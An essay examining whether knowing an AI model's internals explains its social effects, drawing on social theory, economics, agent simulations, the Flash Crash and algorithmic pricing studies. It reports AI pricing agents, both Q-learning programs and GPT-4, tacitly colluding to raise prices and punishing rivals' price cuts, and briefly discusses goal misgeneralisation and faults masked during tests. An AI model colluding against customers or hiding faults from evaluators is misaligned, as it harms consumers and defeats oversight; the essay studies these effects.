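Engineers usually make a problem manageable by drawing a boundary around it. The health-care algorithm's task within that boundary was to predict cost from a patient's records, and it could do that well while the hospital treated patients unfairly. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, draws on Selbst and colleagues (2019) and others for the view that evaluating a model's social impact also requires studying the processes that shape its design and use. The algorithm is strong evidence for this view.

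It is weaker evidence that internal knowledge is useless. The design documents were enough to predict the bias because the algorithm had learned roughly what its developers trained it to learn. Neural networks don't always do so. Großmann discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a model behaves competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The documents would then describe a goal the model didn't have, and people would need to test the model or look inside it.

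### Many mechanisms, one effect

A simple formula, a decision tree or a neural network could have predicted health-care costs well, and any of them would have disadvantaged Black patients. If different mechanisms can produce the same social effect, the details of any one mechanism seem irrelevant to explaining that effect. This argument for looking outside the model comes closest to showing that knowing how the model works is useless.

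Fazelpour gives a definition that helps here. Let L(h) be the average error of a model h on some data, and let h* be the model with the smallest error. The set of accurate models contains every h for which

L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε,

where ε is a small amount of extra error that people are willing to tolerate. In practice this set often contains many models. They perform about equally well, but they can differ substantially in how fair they are and how easily people can interpret them.

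Equal accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee equal effects. Two models might each judge the same 1,000 loan applications and get 50 wrong. If they make the same kinds of error on loans of similar size, the bank loses about the same amount with either model. But if their errors don't overlap, switching models would change the decision for 100 applicants. Which mechanism the bank uses matters a great deal to each of those applicants, even though it hardly affects the bank's losses.

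The argument is stronger if the two models give the same output for every input. Then any effect that works through their outputs will also be the same, whatever their mechanisms. But this is hard to establish, because two models may agree on every case anybody has tested and disagree on an unusual one. People who understand the mechanisms can better predict where the models will disagree. So the argument shows that understanding the mechanisms adds little only where tests have already revealed the outputs that matter.

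Fazelpour draws a more hopeful conclusion from the gap between models and their effects. He argues that giving up some of a model's accuracy to make it fairer or easier to interpret can sometimes promote both accuracy and the quality it was traded for, because the decision is what finally matters and the model is only one contributor to it. A less accurate model therefore need not lead to less accurate decisions, as people often assume it must. For example, a doctor might make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model if she could tell when to overrule it.

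### Effects that belong to no single model

A model's market share can halve without any change to its weights if a competitor releases a better one. Many social effects also depend on what others do. A model that improves cover letters can help a job applicant who is the only one to use it. If all the applicants use it and it helps them equally, there is still only one job, and it may go to the same person who would have got it without the model. As with the single A in Garfinkel's class, an explanation of the effect has to include the other applicants and the rule that only one is hired.

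Some effects also come from machines responding to one another. Rahwan and colleagues mention flash crashes, sudden falls in financial markets that interacting trading algorithms can cause without anyone intending them. They also describe a contest between attackers, who design inputs to fool AI systems, and developers, who respond with new defences. They compare this contest to the one between predators and prey, and doubt that anyone can easily understand it by studying each machine separately.

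Großmann makes a related argument about alignment, the goal of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. In his title, he calls alignment neither solvable nor sufficient. On the second point, he argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents may not be an aligned group.

Großmann supports this with several experiments from 2026. Shen and colleagues built organisations of agents from models trained to follow the ethical principles in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which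 agents interacted could substantially alter their collective decision, even when the models and prompts stayed the same. Großmann acknowledges that none of these experiments established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The result about order is particularly relevant because the models didn't change. Suppose three agents must answer yes or no, and one favours yes while the other two favour no. The first to answer gives its own opinion, and each of the others copies the agent before it. All three answer yes if the agent that favours yes goes first, and no if either of the others does. You can't predict the group's decision from a complete description of all three agents, because that description leaves out the order.

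But once somebody supplies the order, you can get the answer from the description. This is why Großmann's argument has less force against interpretability than against alignment. Calling an agent aligned is a judgement of its behaviour, and knowing that every agent is aligned may reveal little about the group. With full internal interpretability, people could predict how each agent would respond to anything another agent might send it. They would still need to know how the agents were connected, and what the people and institutions around them were doing. The need for outside facts therefore applies to both alignment and interpretability, but the claim that a property of the parts reveals little about the whole applies much less to interpretability, because it provides so much more information about the parts.

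Großmann also cites proofs that checking even simple properties of some neural networks can become infeasible as the networks grow. Like Suzuki and Wang's theorem, these proofs bear on whether a model's internals can be fully interpreted, so they don't settle the question about social effects.

Tests of models have a similar limit. Alignment benchmarks usually score a model's outputs on fixed inputs, while real users ask follow-up questions and decide what to believe. A 2026 audit of sixteen alignment benchmarks found none that measured whether a system helped its users check its answers. The researchers also tested three leading models with several kinds of scaffold, which is extra structure that guides how a model deals with a user. A scaffold meant to support checking raised one model's score for such support to the maximum and left another's essentially unchanged.

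These findings concern evaluation, and they support O'Keefe as much as Narayanan and Kapoor. Testing a model without its scaffold, or the scaffold with a different model, could mislead evaluators about how the model would behave in use. Interpretability might help explain why the scaffold worked on only one of the two models, and perhaps help predict its effect on models it hasn't been tried on.

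### Why some models spread

All of this takes the models in use as given. Rahwan and colleagues also ask why those models are in use and others are not, applying Tinbergen's question about function to machines. They say that institutions such as companies, hospitals and governments select them. A successful trading strategy spreads when its developers move to another firm or when rivals learn to copy it. A driverless car that doesn't put its own passengers first may sell badly unless regulators step in.

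Social media is their most troubling example. A site that maximises engagement, the time and attention people give it, may increase political polarisation. But a site that doesn't maximise engagement may lose out to one that does, or go out of business. An engineer who fully understood the first site's algorithm could explain how it chose each post, but she would need to know about the competition between sites to explain why so many of them have similar algorithms.

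Selection can also undo a repair. Suppose a regulator identifies the exact mechanism by which one algorithm promotes divisive posts and makes the company remove it. Many mechanisms can produce much the same effect, so if the company still earns more when people stay longer, its engineers will probably find another. The regulator may do better to change what the company earns money from.

This shows that knowing how models work internally is not enough to explain which ones become common, and sometimes not enough to control what they do. But institutions can select only for what they notice. A car buyer may notice a smooth ride but not a rare fault in the software that provides it. Rahwan and colleagues point out that a software update can instantly spread a change in one car's behaviour to millions of others. If the change includes such a fault, the market won't remove it until it has caused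 accidents, whereas an engineer who understood the software might find it before the update went out.

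## The case for working out social effects from knowledge of the parts

Someone who accepts that social effects arise outside the model might still hope to derive them from a description of the model, the people around it and the rules that connect them. The three agents that copied one another were a small example, since knowing how each agent behaved and the order in which they answered was enough to work out the group's decision. Economists call this kind of account microfoundations. It explains a large-scale pattern, such as inflation, by the behaviour and interaction of the people and firms that produce it.

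The sociologist James Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), defends explaining social systems through their parts, mostly on practical grounds. There are too few large social systems for statistical comparison to rule out enough rival hypotheses, whereas researchers have plenty of data on individuals. A government's policy takes effect only through the people who carry it out. Coleman also expects knowledge of how people's actions combine to hold up better than a correlation between two surface features of a society. He allows exceptions, such as weather forecasting, where recent weather nearby may be a better guide than a model of interacting air masses.

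Coleman considers an explanation deep enough if it tells people how to intervene. He thinks social scientists can usually stop at the individual and leave what happens inside people to psychology. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a market with AI agents could usually stop at what each agent does in each situation. It would cover an agent's computation only if somebody needed to change that behaviour or predict behaviour that tests had missed.

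### A food market in three steps

Coleman's diagram, often called Coleman's boat, has three steps: social conditions shape individuals, individuals act, and their actions combine into a social result. His favourite example was Max Weber's thesis about the Protestant ethic, which holds that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values changed their economic conduct, and that their conduct helped bring about capitalism. Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, treats each step as a claim about how changing one thing would change another. He also quotes Coleman's complaint that Weber says almost nothing about the last step, in which the conduct of many separate believers produced an economic system.

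Suppose a food-delivery company in a town starts offering AI assistants that order for their users. The first step is to work out how the service changes each person's situation. Customers can now get dinner without reading a menu. Restaurant owners, who use AI agents to answer enquiries, discover that the assistants usually take the first acceptable offer they get.

In the second step, people act on their new situation. Customers hand over their ordering, and owners buy cheaper ingredients to pay for software that replies faster. In the third step, these decisions combine. Restaurants that reply fast take most of the trade, some slower ones with better food close, and meals in the town get worse, although no customer or owner set out to make them worse.

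A full understanding of the assistants' internals would explain why they take the first offer, and the story depends on that fact. But it would not show what the owners would cut to pay for the software, or how many good restaurants had enough savings to survive a bad year.

The third step is usually the hardest. Ylikoski takes Coleman's key message to be that adding up what individuals do gives the social result only in exceptional cases. *Causal pathways through Coleman's boat* (2012) describes a simulation game that Coleman uses to illustrate what else is needed. The game has roles that give players their goals, and rules about which moves they can make, in what order, and how each move affects the other players. Agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many interacting actors, include similar roles and rules. *Social mechanisms and ABM methods* (2014) presents these models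 as a way to work out the third step.

Working out social effects from knowledge of the parts can magnify small errors. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once enough others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the first person riots alone. An observer who is off by one about a single person, and right about the other 99, can therefore predict 100 rioters when there will be only one.

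This is a reason to distrust a common shortcut in economics, letting one imaginary household stand for all households. The economist Alan Kirman objected in 1992 that proper microfoundations must come from direct interaction between different individuals.

### Why old statistics fail under a new policy

Economists' interest in microfoundations owes a great deal to Robert Lucas, who in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) attacked how other economists used statistical models to compare policies. They estimated relations between quantities such as income and spending from past data, and assumed these would hold under a new policy. But people decide how much to spend, invest or produce partly by what they expect to happen, and a new policy can change those expectations. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique.

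One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The leading statistical models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's simple alternative, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but can't tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. It therefore produces somewhat more. For the whole economy,

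output = normal output + k × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where k is a positive number. If people expect inflation of 2 percent and it turns out to be 4 percent, output rises above normal. An economist with data from a period in which expectations stayed put would see a dependable link between inflation and output. But if the government then keeps inflation at 4 percent, people come to expect 4 percent, the difference in the brackets falls to zero, and output returns to normal.

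Lucas also estimates how large such errors can be, using a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had calculated its effect as if firms expected the credit to last for ever. But governments offer such credits to revive a weak economy, and a firm that expects the credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. In Lucas's model, the increase in the equipment firms want when the credit comes on is proportional to

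1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d).

Here r is the annual cost of capital and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. The probability that a credit in force this year continues next year is p, and the probability that the government introduces the credit next year if it isn't in force this year is q. Lucas sets r at 0.14 and d at 0.15. A credit that firms believe is permanent, with p = 1 and q = 0, gives 0.29. A credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years without it, with p = 0 and q = 0.2, gives 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas expects the ratio to be somewhat smaller in reality, because his model lets firms adjust fully within a year.

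Someone who knows how firms decide can therefore forecast the effect of an untried policy, which the old statistics alone don't allow. In Y = F(m, u, e), a change in e also changes u, and records of Y under the old e don't show by how much. The delivery company would have the same problem if it used years of sales to human customers to predict how much a restaurant would earn from good food once assistants did the ordering.

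But the parts in Lucas's argument are people's decisions and expectations, and he doesn't need to know anything about their brains. His argument favours knowing how each part would respond to new conditions, whether we learn that by looking inside the part or by watching it. He also grants that the old models forecast the short term well. He thinks people's responses to a policy become predictable only when people understand the policy as a settled rule. A company that keeps changing its AI model without telling anyone is more like a government that makes arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and Lucas believes no conceivable economic model could forecast the effects of such decisions.

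Governments also respond to circumstances. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman cites work showing that Lucas's critique also applies to the approach he and Thomas Sargent recommended, and proposes modelling how policymakers choose policies. A microfounded account of an AI system's effects would likewise have to include the developers, who retrain a model partly in response to what its users do.

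### When more detail explains less

Even a correct derivation from the parts can be a poor explanation. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, in papers from around 1990, discuss a closed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule strikes the glass hard enough to break it, and in principle a physicist could trace that molecule's path. But if it had missed, another would almost certainly have broken the flask. They say the temperature "programs" for the cracking because it makes it almost certain that some molecule will break the glass. Unlike an account of the molecule's path, a program explanation cites the temperature and so shows that the flask would have cracked anyway.

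The philosopher James Woodward makes a similar point with a requirement he calls proportionality, which is that a good explanation describes the cause in enough detail to show when the effect would have been different, and leaves out detail that would have made no difference. In an example he takes from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet chip. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the chip was scarlet is true, but it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson one. Saying that it pecked because the chip was red is more informative, even though it is less detailed.

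A rough statistical version of the idea uses C for a coarse description of a cause and D for the detail beneath it. The detail adds nothing to an explanation of Y if

P(Y | C, D) = P(Y | C),

so that anybody who already knows C can predict Y no better by also learning D. Woodward's own version concerns what would happen to Y if somebody changed D while holding C fixed.

In the imaginary town, C could be the assistants' habit of taking the first acceptable offer, and D the computation that produces it. Suppose the assistants come from four companies, and each company's model has the habit for a different internal reason. A detailed account of one model would then be like the path of the molecule. It would suggest that the good restaurants closed because of that model's circuitry, even though three quarters of the assistants would have rewarded speed without it. A coarse explanation would cover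 all four models and help the delivery company find a remedy that works for all of them, such as holding back every offer until the slower restaurants have replied.

On these accounts, a detailed mechanism can be a worse explanation of a social fact than a coarse one. In *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat*, Little (2012) applies a similar idea to Coleman's diagram. He accepts that societies consist of people acting, but denies that every explanation of one social fact by another has to pass through individuals. Other sciences don't always descend to a lower level to explain what happens at their own, and he thinks social science doesn't have to either.

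But models that behave alike in every test may still differ in an unusual case, so C could be too coarse for, say, an order over $1,000. The right level of detail also depends on which outcome needs explaining. The habit of taking the first offer may explain why the town's meals got worse, but not why one customer's dinner came from one restaurant rather than the one next door. Jackson and Pettit also accept detailed explanations, because detailed and coarse explanations give different information about the same event.

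### A thousand simulated people

To derive a social effect, researchers also need a description of the people involved. Language models can provide one easily, because a researcher can prompt a model to answer as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI system interviewed each participant for two hours, and participants also answered surveys and took part in behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave a language model what each person had said and compared the model's answers to other questions with that person's answers.

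The result that made the study well known appeared under an earlier title, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The 85 percent is a ratio of two accuracy rates, not the share of simulated answers that were right. In the revised study, people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time, and simulations based on interviews matched those answers 69.4 percent of the time, or 87 percent as often. Simulations based only on demographic facts matched them 60.4 percent of the time, so two hours of interview added 9 percentage points. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys reached 72.8 percent.

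A simulation can be fairly accurate about individuals and still distort the population. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions. Among other things, simulated people varied too little, their attitudes lined up too neatly along one dimension, and they reacted too strongly to experiments. Using interviews and surveys together closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between simulations based on demographics and the real participants. An open model that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' answers closed 69.3 percent. Neither approach made the simulated people less hyper-rational in economic games, and the richer data did not improve predictions of economic choices with real incentives.

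These failures matter a great deal for deriving social effects. In Granovetter's crowd, the outcome depends on the few people who will act when hardly anyone else has, and a simulation with too little variety may leave them out. Markets depend on economic choices, where the extra information helped least. The problem may also grow in long simulations, where *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents may become more and more alike.

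Simulated people can also be too helpful. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) reports on 21 people who practised research interviews on simulated interviewees. Nine of them worried that the simulations made interviewing unrealistically easy. One said that real interviewees reveal things bit by bit, but the simulated answers covered everything she wanted to hear, so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions.

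Finding faults in a simulation of people requires testing with real people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) checked its simulator for testing AI interviewers by running five interviewers on simulated participants and then running the same five in 15 real studies with 450 people. Simulating a crowd also requires detailed information about that crowd. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of about 13,000 people at a graduation ceremony, built for emergency planning. Its designers had to specify facts that a language model's weights don't contain: who came with whom, where in the stadium everyone started, how far each person could see, and whose accessibility needs affected how they moved.

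### A market made of AI agents

A simulation of a market whose actors are AI agents can include the agents themselves instead of imitations. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft. Assistant agents bought on behalf of customers, and service agents sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features such as parking or live music.

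The researchers calculated a customer's benefit from a purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is what the customer would gain from getting everything she wanted, and F is 1 if she got all of it and 0 if anything was missing. They set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants a meal that costs $10 on average therefore gains $11 if her assistant buys the right meal for $9, and loses $9 if it buys the wrong one at that price.

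Some models came close to the highest possible total benefit when the assistants received the three best matches directly. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the lists of results were longer. In the restaurant market, lengthening the list from three results to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, by 44 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

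All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, as the assistants in the imaginary town did, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of replying first as 10- to 30-fold, although the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, was 4.5-fold (60 percent for the first offer against 13.3 percent for the third). They warn that businesses might gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell.

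Bansal and colleagues suggest that the habit of taking early offers helps explain why longer lists do harm. An assistant with more results may start more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes it more likely to receive a poor early offer and accept it. This derives a market outcome from the behaviour of the parts, though they present it only as a hypothesis. They reached it by watching what the agents did, without examining the networks' internal workings. Because the habit appeared in models from several developers, they also suspect that it comes from a deeper limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time. Interpretability research could help test that suspicion, and the answer would affect whether to expect the habit in the next generation of models.

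The simulated market lacked one of the steps in Coleman's diagram. Its agents did not learn from earlier rounds, so no business discovered that replying faster was profitable and changed its spending. The simulation therefore could not test the prediction that businesses would race to reply faster. The percentages also may not apply to the much stronger models that developers have released since 2025.

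### Forecasts that somebody could check

If a simulation's published forecast of a social outcome came true, that would be strong evidence against the idea that people who know the parts cannot work out the social effects. There seems to be no well-documented case of a simulation made of language-model agents doing this for something as large as a market or an institution. Park and colleagues tested individual answers and patterns in a sample, and Bansal and colleagues did not compare their market with a real one. Reproducing a past event is weaker evidence because, as *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* warns, agents may repeat what they absorbed about real events in training. A fair test needs an event that happened after the model's training ended.

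An older method, which predicts collective behavior from individual choices, has had at least one success. In the early 1970s, before the BART rail system began carrying commuters across San Francisco Bay, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues studied how individual commuters weighed time against cost, and used this to predict how many would take the train. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), McFadden reports that they forecast 6.3 percent of commuting trips and that the actual share was 6.2 percent. The official forecast, from a model that used aggregate data, was 15 percent. McFadden admits that his team was lucky to come so close.

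This is the kind of success that supporters of the microfoundations view promise, and it required no knowledge of anyone's brain. But commuters are an easy case for Coleman's third step. One person's decision to take the train has little effect on the next person's, so adding up the decisions gives nearly the right total. In the town with the AI assistants, by contrast, every restaurant's best decision depends on how fast the others reply.

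### Managing without a complete account

Perhaps a complete account at either level is both impossible and unnecessary. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, which is scattered among millions of people and could not be collected by any single mind. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though most of them don't know why it is scarce. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, but his point also applies to the formula for harm from false answers. What people will ask a model, and which answers they will act on, depends on many local facts that neither interpretability researchers nor sociologists will fully gather.

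In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can reliably estimate its risks in advance. They therefore want policy to aim at resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, including harm that nobody foresaw. A hospital that can switch to paper records, for example, can keep working through many kinds of software failure without having predicted any of them. They favour measures such as reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

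But paper records don't help if the software keeps running and recommends slightly wrong doses that nobody notices. Each preparation protects against only some harms, so a hospital with a limited budget has to choose which ones to make. Incident reports can guide that choice for harms that people have already suffered and recognised. If a fault is rare, or is masked by the model's behaviour during tests, the first warning may have to come from someone who has studied the model's internal workings.

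## What happened when fully known algorithms were put to use

Some algorithms are so short that anyone can learn the whole rule in a minute. People who know such a rule have full internal interpretability, so if its effects still surprise them, the cause can't be a hidden mechanism. The most likely cause is coupling, where one system's outputs become inputs to another system or a person.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

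In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were asking more than $23 million for a biology book, The Register reported in *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why and explains it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his lab had wanted another copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic from 1992 that was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

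Eisen kept returning to the page and inferred both sellers' rules from their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook's price is b before a round, its price after the round is

b′ = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × b ≈ 1.268 × b.

Both prices therefore rose by almost 27 percent a round. Starting from profnath's $1,730,045.91, the rules give bordeebook a price of about $2.198 million, then profnath $2.194 million, bordeebook $2.788 million and profnath $2.783 million. The next bordeebook price is $3,536,674, within two dollars of the price Eisen saw at the end of his second day. At this rate, a copy that starts at $135 would reach $23.7 million in about 51 rounds, or seven weeks.

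The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

Each rule makes sense by itself. Eisen guesses that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He suspects that bordeebook did not own one and would have had to buy it from someone else after making a sale, so it set its price well above the competition and hoped its excellent customer ratings would attract a buyer anyway. If the other seller had kept its price at $40, bordeebook's rule would have set a price of $50.82 and left it there. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, their prices would have fallen by about a third of a percent a round.

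Anyone who knew both multipliers could have predicted the spiral, because prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two is greater than 1. Each seller presumably knew only its own rule, but could have inferred the other's, as Eisen did, if someone there had been watching the prices. Eisen points out that neither program had a "sanity check", and a simple upper limit on the price would have stopped the spiral even if the seller didn't know the other's rule.

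### A selling program that ignored the price

US share prices collapsed on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and mostly recovered within 40 minutes, an event now known as the Flash Crash. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the crash to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set out to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-minis, 75,000 contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

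The company gave the job to a program with a very short rule. If V is the number of contracts that all traders exchanged in the previous minute, the program aimed to sell

S = 0.09 × V

contracts a minute. It took no account of the price or of how long the sale was taking.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' account of what followed. The program started at 2:32, when prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were getting scarce. At first, high-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the contracts, as did long-term investors and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

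Then the high-frequency traders began selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the combined selling pushed the E-mini down about 3 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing the same ones back and forth, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in shares at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 level.

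The rule is based on the assumption that heavy trading means the market can absorb more sales, which is often reasonable but was wrong during those 14 seconds. The trades raised the program's target for the following minute by about 2,430 contracts (9% of 27,000), although the traders had taken only about 200 off the market.

Anyone who read the rule could have seen that it would keep selling as the market fell. Whether this would cause a crash depended on who else was trading. The report also describes an earlier sale of as many contracts by the same company. That sale took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May, and was done partly by hand and partly with programs that did take price and time into account. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported the protest of the company, Waddell & Reed, that its trades were about 1 percent of the day's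 volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. Both statements may well be true, but 6 May was not a normal day, and no single trader could see how many buyers were about to withdraw.

Explaining the crash took a long time, even though regulators had access to trading records. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that they published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September, and argument about the causes continued for years. Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before, including which account made it. They found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with the price in the same way during the crash as before it, whereas slower intermediaries changed their behaviour. Together these two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. In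 a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of slower participants.

If this is right, a major group of traders helped produce an extraordinary day in the market while behaving much as they usually did. Even careful observation of those traders on ordinary days would not have shown how a very large, indifferent seller would affect their market.

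Other researchers emphasise a breakdown in the usual link between E-minis and a fund that tracks the same index, or warning signs in the trading hours before. Analysts even disagree about what the selling program did. The data company Nanex argued that it never placed orders designed to execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that kind. The 9 percent rule fixes how much to sell but not what kind of order to use, so calling this algorithm "fully known" is an overstatement.

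### Prices from a table of 3,375 numbers

In a computer experiment, researchers can inspect every algorithm and every connection between them. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two firms sell similar products and let separate programs set their prices. The programs learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. They start with no knowledge of the market, are not told to cooperate and cannot send each other messages.

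Each program can charge one of 15 prices, and it bases its choice on the two prices that the firms charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 such pairs. For each pair and each price it might charge next, the program stores an estimate of the resulting long-run profit, so its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random in order to explore, and it does this less and less often as time goes on. After each period it updates a single number in the table:

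new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value for the next pair).

In this formula, which is the whole mechanism, α is the weight of new experience, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with present profit. The main experiment uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose the old value is 5, the firm has just earned 0.3, and the best value for the new pair of prices is 6. The last bracket equals 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the new value is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15.

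Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome by

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the average profit per firm once learning has finished, πN is the profit under ordinary competition and πM is the profit if a single monopolist set both prices. Competition gives 0 and monopoly gives 1. With two firms, Δ was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings, and 85 percent in the main experiment. It was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

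To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn to compete, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its price too, and the two usually returned to their earlier prices after five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program dropped to about 1.54. Economists call such a response punishment, and it made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that later losses counted for much less, Δ fell to 16 percent, as one would expect if the threat of punishment had been keeping prices up.

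Calvano and colleagues write that they know what the programs "would do in any possible circumstances", but they still found the programs' strategies hard to describe. Each strategy is a list of 225 responses, and the lists varied so much between sessions that averaging them hid the pattern. The researchers had to experiment on the programs to understand them, even though they could read every number in them.

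A single program's table also doesn't determine the price. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, Δ dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent before it recovered. Each program started with the same table as before, so the high prices had depended on the combination of the two original tables. Someone with both tables could start from any two prices and look up every later price in turn.

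Before learning begins, there are no finished tables to read. The researchers knew the learning rule, the customers' behaviour and exactly how the programs would interact, but they still say that deriving the result mathematically seems out of reach, because each program is learning about a rival that is also changing. They found the result by running the programs, which took a few seconds of computer time per session.

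Real firms might never reach this point, because the programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of the settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle into stable behaviour, or about eight years if a period lasted five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of the inner workings of Q-learning, concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive behaviour only on timescales irrelevant to the firm. It also objects that the competitors in such experiments are committed to using the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had pointed out that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms might train their programs before using them. Their own test with new partners makes training beforehand less worrying, since most of what a program learns with one rival is of little immediate use with another.

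The objection about time shows how knowing how an algorithm works can bear on a social question. Q-learning is slow because it updates one number at a time, which is a reason to doubt that it will raise prices in shops. Timing the programs would have given the same reason, even to someone who didn't know how they worked.

### Pricing agents built on language models

A language model comes already trained, so a firm could use one to set prices immediately. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 into essentially the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, the model received recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the rival also being a computer.

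The researchers compared two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When the researchers asked them, agents given the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so a few harmless-looking words changed what customers paid without giving either agent information it lacked. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related result, in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating directly.

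GPT-4 writes out plans before it sets a price, and Fish and colleagues searched these plans for the reasons behind its pricing. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its behaviour, so the researchers rewound the simulation, deleted an agent's notes, gave it a single plan about avoiding price wars and ran the period again. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the markup a monopolist would charge. Plans about undercutting the rival lowered it by nearly the same amount. The researchers deleted the notes in both tests, so the deletion can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

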